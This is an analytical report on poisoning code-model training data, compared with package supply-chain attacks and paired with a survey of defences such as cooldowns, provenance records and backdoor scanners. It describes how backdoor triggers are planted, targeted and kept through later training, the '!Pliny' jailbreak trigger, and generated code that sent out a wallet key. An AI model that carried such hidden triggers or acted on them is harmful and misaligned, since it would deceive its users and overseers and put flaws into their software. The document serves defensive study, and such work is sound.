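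Feedback differs just as much. Jia Tan could install a release on a test machine, log in and see whether the backdoor worked. A poisoner has to wait for a new model and can then easily try the trigger on it, but a normal answer has several possible explanations. The developer may never have collected the files, the filter may have removed them, or the model may have learned the behaviour and then lost it in later training.

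Published experiments can make poisoning look easier than it is. Fendley and colleagues note that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore test whether the attack works. An attacker could run such tests for a model whose data and training code are public, if they could afford the computers, but would have to guess for a commercial model whose training details are secret.

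An attacker's control over who is harmed depends on the trigger. According to Banerjee, testers will probably set off a broad trigger, such as any American codebase, before the model's release. They will probably miss an obscure phrase, but almost no potential victims will set it off either. He suggests that an attacker who has already broken into an organisation could add the phrase to its code. This helps only attackers who already have access, and they may have simpler ways to do damage.

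Hu and colleagues' more successful trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on computers at the AI company Anthropic. The agents reacted even to paths that had not appeared in the poisoned data. An attacker could therefore target an organisation by name without access to its machines. But the organisation would still have to use a poisoned model, and anyone else using that model with the same word in a file path would also trigger the attack.

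The xz attacker's private key also prevented rivals from using the backdoor, whereas anyone who finds a planted weakness such as ECB mode can exploit it. This should especially worry a government, because its own companies might use the poisoned model, and a rival intelligence service could then exploit the flaw in their software.

An attacker can partly get around this by training the agent to download a script from a fixed web address. Whoever controls the address can change what the script does at any time, so the attacker regains some control over timing. A rival who learns the trigger can only make the agent fetch the attacker's script. But defenders can block the address once they know it, and if the attacker loses it before a poisoned model is released, the work is wasted.

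### Does planted behaviour survive later training?

After fine-tuning a model, many developers use preference training, which makes the better of two answers more likely, and reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. Any of these stages could weaken behaviour learned from a few poisoned files.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to put vulnerabilities into code when a trigger appeared, and found that the backdoors stayed active through safety training, including reinforcement learning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues note that Hubinger's team planted the behaviour after pretraining, with large amounts of malicious data, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker could get such access.

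Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied fine-tuning and preference training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after this later training, making the models write gibberish after a trigger, repeat confidential instructions, or favour one product over another. The fourth, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not persist, which seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. The gibberish attack, which taught the simplest behaviour, persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

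Three papers from 2026 take the question further:

| Experiment | Where the poison went in | Later clean training | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining data, 0.1% | Fine-tuning | About 40% of the effect in the smallest model, under 15% in the two largest |
| Zhan and colleagues | A finished model | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Success fell from 100% to between 7% and 20% |
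| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining data, 0.1% | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Success on 92.7% of prompts with the "anthropic" paths, 10.5% with a rare string |

The bottom row is for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if it issued the attacker's command at least once. The success rate for a single try could therefore be as low as 3% with the "anthropic" paths and 0.3% with the rare string. So the figures don't mean that the agent usually obeyed, though an attacker may not need it to, since an agent in daily use gets many tries.

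Two of these experiments show that clean fine-tuning can either weaken a backdoor or teach the model the skill it needs to act on one. Zhan and colleagues trained coding agents to upload a file of passwords when they saw a certain comment in the code. Clean fine-tuning removed most of this behaviour, and reinforcement learning then barely changed the rest. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor hardly showed until after fine-tuning. They explain that the model first had to learn the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands.

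The evidence on model size also conflicts. The backdoor grew stronger with size in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, but larger models kept less of the poison in the one by Graf and colleagues. Hu and colleagues taught their models a fixed command for a specific situation, while Graf and colleagues tried to give theirs a mild preference for one company over another, with no trigger. Perhaps later training has more chances to disturb a general preference than a rule for a situation it never covers. None of these pretraining experiments used a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

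Banerjee gives an accidental example from a commercial model. The developers of Grok 4 trained it on posts from the social network X, which included many prompts by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator for getting around safety rules. According to Banerjee, typing "!Pliny" was then enough to make the model ignore its safety rules.

The amount of poison is another reason for caution. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, 0.1% was about 100 million tokens. When they used only 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 tries each, but this was a single training run. They did not test the "anthropic" paths with so little poison. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to produce gibberish, but they say they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic later training.

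No experiment here covers the case closest to xz, in which a model learns from public files to write subtle flaws and still writes them after all later training. In *Sleeper Agents*, a model learned to write such flaws, but not from public files. Hu and colleagues used pretraining data that an outsider could have supplied, but their attack used a fixed command that the model could memorise. They leave open whether an attack that tailors the flaw to each program would last as long.

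Reinforcement learning might not remove such a flaw. Zhan and colleagues rewarded their agents for solving programming tasks, and the trigger didn't appear in that training. Even if it had, a program that encrypts data in ECB mode could still have passed every test of whether it works. This kind of training would discourage the flaw only if the tests also checked for security.

### When the training method changes

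The xz attacker had some warning that systemd might drop liblzma, because the developers discussed the change in public. A poisoner may get no warning, because an AI company can change its filters or its sources without telling anyone. Files that took years to place may then be useless.

One such change is the use of synthetic data, where developers have a model rewrite public files before training on them, as was done for UltraData-Code. Graf and colleagues tested rewriting on several kinds of poisoned text. It removed the signal from gibberish and from repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, presumably because rewriting is meant to preserve a text's meaning. An insecure encryption setting might survive if the rewriting model treats it as part of what the program is supposed to do, or disappear if the model corrects it. A trigger that depends on one odd line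 is probably less likely to survive.

Developers also train models for longer after pretraining. Cursor, for example, gave Kimi K2.5 more pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and then large-scale reinforcement learning. Someone who poisoned public code years earlier could not have planned for all of these stages. Some developers also add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that gives high-quality data more weight. Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how this stage affects planted behaviour.

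An attacker who supplies the model can prepare a backdoor for later training. Zhan and colleagues developed a method that strengthens a backdoor before release and makes it more compatible with ordinary fine-tuning. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the backdoor's success rate after all later training rose from 20% to 76%. The method adjusts the model's parameters directly, so an attacker who can only publish files cannot use it. This again favours an attacker in Thompson's position over one who works through public data.

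### The cost of repair

Debian went back to an older version of xz the day Freund reported the backdoor. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, it stopped its build machines two days later to reinstall them, in case the malicious code had spread. The cleanup was a nuisance, but everyone knew which two releases were bad and had a good one to return to.

The owner of a poisoned model may not know when the poisoned files entered its training data. If the files had been public for years, the previous model could have the same backdoor. Training a new model from scratch is expensive and helps only if someone has found the poisoned files. Further fine-tuning is cheaper, but the results of Zhan and colleagues suggest it may leave part of the backdoor in place.

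The code that the model has already written would also need repair. Banerjee imagines a coding agent that inserts subtle flaws for nine months before anyone discovers them. Governments and companies can't tell safe code from poisoned code, so they rewrite years of work. He presents this as hypothetical and doubts that so broad a backdoor would stay hidden. Repair would be easier if investigators knew which flaw to look for. They could search for every use of ECB mode in an afternoon, but a thousand different mistakes in login checks would look like ordinary bad programming.

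Poisoning may therefore appeal to an attacker who wants to do lasting damage, even though it is hard to control. It is a poor substitute for the backdoor Jia Tan put in xz if the attacker wants to enter a particular server next month.

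## Who might poison code training data for years, and has anyone tried?

An attacker who spends years poisoning code models must want something that a stolen login or a malicious package couldn't give them sooner. The plausible candidates are intelligence services, criminals, campaigners against AI, and people who already work for a company that trains models. There are real cases involving criminals and campaigners, but we mostly have to infer what intelligence services and insiders might do from what they have done elsewhere.

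### Intelligence services

Some intelligence services have been far more patient than Jia Tan. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. For decades the company sold governments machines whose messages the two services could read, according to an internal CIA history that journalists reported on in 2020. A service that patient could easily spend a few years uploading code.

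But the same case suggests that it might prefer to control the supplier. The two services owned the supplier, so they could decide how the machines worked and test them before anyone bought one. Someone who scatters files across GitHub doesn't have that control. The nearest equivalent today would be to buy or infiltrate a company that trains code models.

Poisoning would be most useful against an organisation that writes its own software, installs few outside packages and is hard to break into. A model that its programmers trusted could put the same flaw into many programs, and each instance would pass for a mistake. Attackers don't need such a roundabout approach for most targets, since a phishing email or an unpatched server may let them in within a month. North Korean groups have mostly chosen quick methods, and whoever was behind Jia Tan chose to compromise a package. These are inferences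 about what an intelligence service would want, because none of this evidence involves a known attempt to poison a code model.

The closest documented effort concerns news and comes from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, 150 of them according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites only republish material from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network probably aimed to reach AI systems more than human readers, and called this "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers behind the term more cautiously called the intent "potential".

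NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers, as Meduza (2025) reports. The questions were about stories the network had spread, so the figure is a poor measure of how often chatbots repeat the claims in ordinary conversations. NewsGuard also wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page soon after it appears, without being trained on it, so the answers don't show that the models had learned the claims.

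The network is therefore decent evidence that someone will publish propaganda in bulk partly for machines to read, but poor evidence about whether anyone would poison code. Republishing articles takes little skill, and a false claim only needs to be repeated, whereas a planted flaw has to fit the victim's program and go unnoticed there.

### Criminals

In November 2024 a man asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency on pump.fun, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. The platform had no official interface for automated trading, so unofficial interfaces had appeared, some of them fraudulent. ChatGPT wrote code that sent his wallet's private key to one of the fraudulent ones. After several rounds of debugging with ChatGPT's help, he ran the finished script and lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes.

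In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the theft from his published conversation. They also cite an investigation that found the thieves had spread documentation for the fake service across GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, all sites that programmers use. Chen and colleagues add that the thieves wanted both people and AI systems to find the documentation. That intent is harder to establish than the posting itself, because the thieves would have posted in the same places to fool people alone.

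That overlap makes the method attractive to a thief. Fake documentation can deceive programmers on the day it goes up, so the thief doesn't have to wait for a training run, and any model later trained on it brings in more victims without further work. The operation was still active in August 2025, though its main site had moved to a new address. A model trained on the old documentation could keep recommending the old address, which is a drawback for a thief who has to keep changing addresses.

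Few criminals would have reason to plan further ahead than this, since stolen logins and fake packages can pay within hours.

### Scam addresses that nobody needed to plant

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the pump.fun case was isolated. They took 28,570 pages that were still readable from two databases of known scam sites. A language model read each page and invented programming tasks for which a developer might use a similar service. This produced about 265,000 requests. Four models that the study dates to 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) wrote code for them, and three commercial scam detectors checked every web address in the results.

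On average, 4.24% of the programs contained an address that at least one detector flagged. The rate should be far lower for an ordinary programmer, because every request here began with a scam page.

As a stress test, the researchers next chose 1,377 requests for which all four models had written a malicious address, and gave them to seven models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, writing a malicious address for 12.9% of the requests, and DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 did worst, at 47.3%. Gemini's rate was lower in large part because its filters blocked 40% of the requests. Among the programs it wrote, 22% contained a malicious address, close to GPT-5's 25%. Newer models have since superseded most of the seven.

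The number 1,377 is itself revealing. If each model had failed on 4.24% of requests independently of the others, the expected number of requests on which all four failed would have been about one:

$$265{,}000 \times 0.0424^4 \approx 0.9$$

The models tended to fail on the same requests. Part of the reason may be that 342 of the 1,377 requests named a scam site, and the models simply copied the name. But GPT-5 still produced a malicious address for 21% of the other 1,035. Models from different companies would behave like this if they had learned from the same public pages. They might also have guessed the same obvious-sounding domain names, some of which scammers had registered.

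Chen and colleagues had no access to the training data, but they infer from the outputs that the addresses came from it, since the models could not search the web during the main test. The study still makes it quite likely that harmful public material gets through collection and filtering into commercial models without anyone running a campaign against those models.

This should encourage a deliberate poisoner only up to a point. A web address is a fixed string that a model can memorise, much like the planted sentences and commands in the poisoning experiments. The pump.fun request also suited the scammers unusually well because no official documentation competed with theirs. By contrast, an attacker who wanted to change how models encrypt data would have to outweigh many correct examples.

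### Campaigners against AI

Poison Fountain is an open attempt to damage models through their training data, and much of its output is faulty code. It became widely known in January 2026. According to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), the anonymous organisers call machine intelligence a threat to humanity on the project's website and say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source told The Register, which first reported the project, that the organisers work for major American AI companies, but this is unverified.

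Website owners take part in Poison Fountain by setting their servers to send requests from AI crawlers to its feed. The feed generates something new each time, which may be a program that runs but does the wrong thing or a fluent article with invented facts. In one piece of Swift code for saving a record, the feed swapped the branch for when a certain field contains data with the branch for when it is empty, so the code saves an empty value whenever the field contains data.

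Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) traces the idea largely to the study by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 documents could poison a model. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind that study, had warned that anyone can create online content that might end up in a model's training data. But the figure of 250 has little bearing on Poison Fountain, because those documents all taught a response to one rare string. Poison Fountain has no such trigger, so its swapped branches compete with every correct program that saves a record.

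To get a sense of the difference, suppose that faulty code had to make up 1% of a training set before a model became noticeably worse. The 1% is invented. In a collection the size of The Stack v3, with 4.9 trillion tokens, and at 1,000 tokens per page, this would take

$$\frac{0.01 \times 4.9\times 10^{12}}{1000} = 49 \text{ million pages}$$

### How far Poison Fountain has got

The best measurements come from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which traced the feed's output as far as outsiders can. The researchers searched the monthly archives of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, for January to June 2026. They found 14 pages from the feed, ten of code and four of text, all from the developer's own server. The archives had no record of the one independent site that the researchers could identify as passing on the feed.

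This is tiny, but it may not reflect the total, because AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what they fetch or store. Other people have made the feed easier to spread. Miasma, a tool by unaffiliated developers, traps crawlers and serves them Poison Fountain's output. Slopinator packages poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub.

Zhang and colleagues also collected 2,000 responses directly from the feed in August 2026 and had three people check a sample by hand. Of 164 code samples, 66.5% contained a real defect, such as broken logic or the misuse of a library. They then ran the code through the public filters used for StarCoder2, an open code model:

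| Code | Share that passed the filters |
|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered files from GitHub | 95.0% |
| The Stack, already filtered once | 95.3% |

The filters removed bad code at a barely higher rate than good code, and 65.2% of the audited samples that passed were defective. StarCoder2's builders took their data from repositories rather than web pages, so the test shows what would happen if someone uploaded the code to GitHub. The researchers did not train a model, so the test doesn't show any effect on one.

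Sceptics have said from the start that these efforts will have no effect. TechRadar notes that AI companies filter, clean and review their data long before training. Programmers discussing the project online added that the feed is public, so people who build filters can study it too, and that they could use a small language model to check whether a file makes sense. Even on Reddit, where the developer promotes the project, users in 16 of the threads that discussed such tools expected filters to remove their output, while users in 11 expected it to get through.

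The measurements weaken some of these objections. The feed writes something new for each request, so a filter can't just look for copies of known pages. When Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the defects, the models' answers matched the human reviewers' poorly. Their scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the humans scored 0.92 among themselves. However, none of the filters in the study belongs to a commercial AI company. The objection about scale also still holds, because fourteen archived pages are harmless whether or not a filter catches them.

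### Damage in the open, or a hidden trigger

Unlike Poison Fountain's organisers, who want models to get worse for everyone, an attacker who plants a hidden trigger wants the model to keep working well, so that its developer releases it and the victim trusts it.

Organisers of an open campaign to make models worse at programming can advertise, recruit website owners and publish instructions. They may count it as a success if AI companies have to spend more on cleaning data. But if they made a model noticeably worse, its developer would probably see the drop in test scores before release and go back to older data. A trigger does not lower test scores, but publicity would ruin it. Someone who wanted to plant one would learn little from Poison Fountain except how much faulty code the public filters let through.

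The project is, however, vulnerable to a takeover like the one in the xz story. Its developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect on every participating site without the owners doing anything. Someone who took over the feed could therefore replace the general errors with a specific planted behaviour, and the sites would pass it on. Miasma's developers warn in its documentation that they don't control the feed's responses.

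The developer was still maintaining the service in August 2026 and had written more than half of the posts in its Reddit community. This shows persistence, though over months rather than years, and the project seems to depend on very few people. Most campaigners choose other tactics. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 Reddit posts about actions against AI, and only 4.6% concerned data poisoning. Website owners who only want to keep their work out of training can block the crawlers, and over a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to do so by July 2025.

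Campaigners who want a visible result can also get one faster through search than through training data. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) describes how the search engine's AI answers reported in June 2026 that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of a Reddit group devoted to misleading AI had been spreading a story that JD Vance had died of the disease, and the software named Trump instead. As with the Pravda network, the false answer doesn't show that a model had learned anything in training.

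### Insiders

An employee who prepares training data can avoid most of the obstacles that stop an outsider. They may know which files the company will use, how its filters work and when the next training run begins. The company also pays them while they wait.

In at least one public case, an insider interfered with training. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously disrupting the training of a model. The company was able to identify the intern, whose sabotage was closer to Poison Fountain's aim than to planting a hidden trigger.

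An insider's main disadvantage is being easy to identify. Jia Tan could vanish when Freund published his findings, but an insider's employer has their name, their address and probably a log of which files they changed. An insider who wants money could copy the model or the company's secrets and sell them, and one who wants access to customers could put a flaw directly into a product. This is speculation, but years of quiet poisoning would make most sense for someone whom an intelligence service had placed there and could protect.

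If The Register's source is right about Poison Fountain, some people inside AI companies want models damaged. They chose a public feed instead of tampering with their employers' data, perhaps because tampering would have been easier to trace to them.

### What would the absence of a confirmed case show?

None of these cases is a multi-year campaign to plant hidden behaviour in a code model. Poison Fountain is too recent and too public, the Solana thieves did not need a model, and the Pravda network publishes news.

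Even if a thorough search of the public record found no confirmed campaign, the result would be hard to interpret. For a campaign to be confirmed publicly, someone would have to suspect that a model was poisoned, find the files responsible, tell a deliberate flaw from a common mistake, and publish the finding. For most commercial models, only the developer can find those files, and it could delete them without telling anyone.

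Let $p$ be the probability one gave to the existence of such a campaign before looking, and $d$ the probability that the public would know about it by now if it existed. If the public knows of none, the probability falls to

$$P=\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose that someone starts at 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Chance that the public would know of a campaign ($d$) | Probability after finding no case |
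|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

The top row might suit noisy malware in a popular package, which thousands of users can notice and report. Poisoned training data probably belongs nearer the bottom, where a lack of known cases barely lowers the estimated chance of a campaign. But that lack can't raise the estimate either, so someone who thought a campaign unlikely before looking has no reason to think it more likely because it would be hard to detect.

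The value of $d$ also depends on the attacker, as it does for backdoored packages. It is probably fairly high for campaigners, who usually announce themselves, and for thieves, whose victims complain. It is probably low for an intelligence service that has planted a rare trigger but not yet used it.

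## Which defences carry over from packages to training data?

Many defences against malicious packages depend on somebody noticing the attack soon after release. Poisoned training files show far fewer signs of an attack, so these defences protect training datasets less well.

| Defence | Against xz | Against event-stream | Counterpart for training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting before installing | Would have needed about five weeks | Would have needed almost seven weeks | Waiting before training |
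| Signed record of origin | Would have removed a hiding place | Would have removed a hiding place | A record of each file's source |
| Second reviewer | Would have had to inspect the release archive | Would have had to inspect flatmap-stream too | A reviewer who works for the dataset builder |
| Recall | Debian went back to an older version the same day | npm acted six days after the public report | Training again without the files |
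| Automatic scanning | Difficult, since the code was compiled and hidden | Possible in the copy on npm | Scanning the files or the finished model |

### Waiting before installing

Waiting a few days before installing a new release gives others time to discover whether it is malicious. William Woodruff argued for such delays, or cooldowns, in November 2025. Willison (2025) explains in a summary, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, that attacks are usually discovered within hours. People who install updates on the day of release therefore run the greatest risk.

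*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) names Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes updates, and the package managers pnpm, Yarn, Bun, npm and uv among the tools that added cooldowns in 2025 and 2026. Dependabot now waits three days by default, according to a GitHub announcement that Willison quotes.

Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* argues that a cooldown would probably have protected people from the Axios and LiteLLM compromises of March 2026, because the malicious releases were gone within hours. Schneider treats that month's attack on the security scanner Trivy as a different case, because the attackers overwrote many existing versions. A tool that only checks a version's age might accept the overwritten versions.

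A seven-day cooldown would not have stopped the xz or event-stream attacks. For event-stream, the cooldown would have had to be longer and also cover its dependency flatmap-stream, because event-stream 3.3.6 was already 26 days old when the payload appeared in flatmap-stream. The xz backdoor stayed off most servers because new packages take longer than seven days to move from Debian's unstable branch to its stable version.

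If everybody waits to install a new release, though, fewer people run it early and notice that something is wrong. Freund found the xz backdoor because he was using an early version of Debian. A forum thread on Woodruff's proposal, also called *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, mentions Freund's luck and includes the reply that the owner of a hijacked package can discover the problem before anyone downloads it. That is a good answer for stolen logins, but the xz attacker was one of the maintainers.

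A dataset builder could also wait, for instance by leaving out any file that has been public for less than a year. But usually nobody runs the files in the meantime. Suppose that each hidden compromise has a constant chance of discovery per day, and that half of them come to light within a time $h$. The share still hidden after a wait of $t$ is then

$$2^{-t/h}$$

| | Half discovered within | Still hidden after 7 days | Still hidden after a year |
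|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy package | 1 day | 0.8% | Practically none |
| Quiet training file | 71 months | 99.8% | 89% |

The one-day figure is invented. The 71-month figure is the median for npm vulnerabilities from *Original Sin of npm*, and it may be too short here. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* notes that accidental vulnerabilities get through any cooldown because the versions containing them are already old enough. A flaw planted in a training file can get through for the same reason.

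Waiting also doesn't remove malicious files that are already in the dataset. Once a registry removes a release, a package manager can't download it from there, but a dataset builder has to go back at the end of the wait and remove any files since found to be malicious.

### What a signed record of origin proves

A package's provenance is a signed record of the repository, source code version and automated process that produced it. On npm, a project can also register its release process with the registry, which then accepts new versions from that process without a password or permanent key.

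Such records would have made both of the older attacks harder to hide. In each case, the published release contained code that the repository lacked. If users had accepted only packages built automatically from the repository, both attackers would have had to put the malicious code where anyone could read it. But the attackers controlled those repositories, so they could have done this and still obtained a valid record.

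Attackers obtained valid records in 2026. On 9 September, someone used an account belonging to the maintainer of the npm package dforge-mcp for 105 minutes. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) relays an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. The attacker, who could already change the project's main branch, edited three lines so that any change to that branch would start the release process. Fourteen minutes later, the attacker altered the process again so that it could publish unattended.

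The first malicious version didn't work. The next contained GHAPPIER, a loader that fetches further malware in stages and finally gives the attacker remote control of the machine. That version was the package's latest for less than 36 minutes. Its provenance record was valid and correctly identified the attacker's change as the source. CloudSEK said that provenance shows where an artefact was built, but not whether its source can be trusted.

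The compromise of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, on 28 August, didn't even require a stolen account. Programmers use this package to generate code that requests data from a server, and *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen* puts its downloads at roughly 150,000 a week. The project's release process started whenever someone wrote "npm publish" under a proposed change. It did not check who had written the comment, as Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, explains. The attack took four steps:

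1. An outsider proposed changes that contained malicious code.
2. The outsider posted the comment.
3. The release process fetched the proposed code, which no maintainer had accepted, and installed its dependencies.
4. It published the result on npm under the project's own identity.

The attacker published ten malicious versions, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). One of them was 136 times the size of the previous version (5,658,449 bytes against 41,621), so a crude file-size check would have been more useful here than the signature. A cooldown would also have helped, because Socket published its warning 49 minutes after the first malicious stable release, and Wiz's *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen compromised in supply chain attack* (2026) estimates that the malicious stable releases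 were available for about three hours.

In June 2026 attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish at least 32 malicious packages that also had valid records, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. An expert quoted by ReversingLabs describes the same problem in an attack on the TanStack packages.

A dataset builder can keep a similar record for each training file, with its repository, exact version and collection date. If someone secretly swaps files after collection, their contents would no longer match the recorded version. If investigators later expose a repository, the builder can find everything that came from it. The record would be less useful against an attacker who publishes poisoned files in their own repository, because it would still be accurate.

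### Nobody reviews a repository made for collection

Paying Tarr and Collin, who both maintained their projects for nothing, might have prevented both takeovers.

A second reviewer would have found the xz and event-stream attacks harder to spot. In the xz repository, the hidden code looked like test data. In event-stream, the new dependency was harmless when right9ctrl added it. Projects also have to prevent anyone from publishing without review. The attackers in the Red Hat case bypassed review entirely, and the outsider in the Codegen case needed only a comment to get around it.

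Neither defence applies to a repository that someone creates only so that dataset builders will collect it. The attacker is its sole maintainer and can accept any file, so paying overworked maintainers would not prevent the attack. No users depend on the code, so outsiders have little reason to inspect it.

The reviewer would therefore have to work for the dataset builder. Suppose that people spent one minute on each of the 224 million repositories in The Stack v3. At 1,800 working hours a year, this would take

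$$\frac{224\times10^6}{60\times1800}\approx 2{,}100 \text{ years of work}$$

One minute would not be enough to find a disguised flaw anyway.

A builder could instead accept only projects in which several independent people review each other's changes. This would probably exclude a large part of GitHub. An attacker could also invent the reviewers, as the AI agent in AISI's test did with "Lena Brandt". But the rule would make poisoning slower, because the attacker would have to build a convincing community or patiently infiltrate a real one, as Jia Tan did.

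### Recall and retraining

When a package turns out to be malicious, the registry can remove the bad version and users can install a good one. CloudSEK advised users of dforge-mcp to move to version 0.2.22 and to treat any lock file that specified 0.2.21 as a warning sign. Removal doesn't undo the damage, so Sharma told people whose machines had run the Codegen malware to replace every password and key it could have reached.

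The developer of a poisoned model can delete the poisoned files from its dataset just as easily, but the model keeps what it learned from them. If the files were in the fine-tuning data, the developer can go back to the model from before fine-tuning and fine-tune it again without them. If they were in the pretraining data, the only sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without them.

A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic for a training run as six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a single pass through the 4.9 trillion tokens of The Stack v3, this gives

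$$6\times(7\times10^9)\times(4.9\times10^{12})\approx 2.1\times10^{23}\text{ operations}$$

If a processor performs $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the run would take about 143,000 processor-hours and cost roughly $290,000. A model ten times the size would cost ten times as much to train on the same data. The developer would also have to repeat the later training and testing.

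Removing code by known attackers would be much cheaper before training than after. Outsiders can't tell how many companies check their data for accounts that investigators have exposed since the crawl.

Filtering training data by account name would also cause mistakes. GitHub suspended Collin's account along with Jia Tan's, although Collin was a victim. The repositories in the PolinRider campaign belonged to developers whose accounts the attackers had compromised, so a model builder who excluded all of those repositories would lose mostly harmless code. Copies of the malicious files in other people's repositories would remain in the training data.

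Matching the files themselves is more accurate. CloudSEK traced GHAPPIER to 73 infected files in at least 65 public repositories belonging to 22 accounts. A dataset builder with that list could remove those files and any exact copies, and nothing else. To remove a file that teaches a model to write insecure code in the same way, someone first has to work out that it is poisoned.

### Scanning repositories before training

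Detection tools differ in what someone must already have or know before using them:

| Tool | When to use it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| MalTotal | Before training | Source code and a list of functions that malware tends to use |
| CodeGarrison | Before training | Examples made with known poisoning methods |
| Microsoft's scanner | After training | The model's parameters |
| CodeTracer | After a harmful suggestion | The suggestion and all of the fine-tuning data |

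Zhao and colleagues used a scanner called MalTotal to find 564 malicious repositories for $338. It looks for calls to functions that run commands, use the network, handle files, read sensitive data or encrypt things. It starts with a list of 2,147 functions in five programming languages, and a language model finds others in outside libraries. The scanner then traces back from each call to gather the code that affects it. A language model judges only that code, which reduced the text it had to read by 94% in one test.

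The scanner flagged 1,553 repositories. Human reviewers rejected 502 as false alarms and set aside another 487 that were openly labelled as security research or malware collections. The 120,000 repositories came from a list of projects with suspicious popularity, such as apparently fake stars, so malicious code is probably rarer elsewhere on GitHub.

Scanning all 224 million repositories in The Stack v3 at the same price would cost about $630,000. If the scanner flagged them at the same rate, people would have to check 2.9 million of them. The number would probably be lower for ordinary repositories, but paying people to check them could easily cost more than the scan.

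MalTotal would probably have missed the xz backdoor, which was a compiled program in a disguised test file. It might have caught event-stream's payload, because flatmap-stream decrypted hidden text and ran it, but only if someone had scanned the copy on npm.

Poisoned training files are harder for the scanner to catch because they don't have to do anything malicious. The scanner skips projects without any of the functions on its list, so it could miss insecure code in a comment, which isn't a function call. It does check encryption, so it might examine a file that uses ECB mode, but it would then have to classify the weak setting as malicious rather than careless. Zhao and colleagues warn that comments in the code could mislead the language model that makes this classification.

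CodeGarrison checks code for poisoning directly. In *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025) trained it on clean code and on code altered with four poisoning methods, and it classified 93.5% of the samples correctly. When they left one method at a time out of the training data, accuracy stayed above 92% for three of them but fell from 90.3% to 60.9% for the fourth. An attacker who invents a new method might therefore get past CodeGarrison.

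### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

Microsoft's scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. When given only the special markers that structure a chat, such a model may reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

The scanner collects this text, picks out possible triggers and tests how the model responds to each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output much more predictable. The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often work too, and in some models a single token was enough.

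Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with planted backdoors, and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Backdoors that produce insecure code are harder to detect, because the flaw takes a different form in each program. The scanner could also miss triggers like the one in Mada's experiment. His models recognised the Linux kernel from the surrounding code, so there may be no short string to recover.

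### Tracing a bad suggestion to its source

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeTracer, a tool that takes a harmful suggestion reported by a user and searches the fine-tuning data for the files that caused it.

A language model first describes the unsafe behaviour and extracts the harmful piece of code, $c$. CodeTracer divides each training file $d$ into functions $d_1,\dots,d_n$ and uses another model, $f$, to turn every piece of code into a list of numbers. Similar code gets similar numbers. The score of a file depends on its most similar function:

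$$H(c,d)=\max_{1\le i\le n}\operatorname{sim}\bigl(f(c),f(d_i)\bigr)$$

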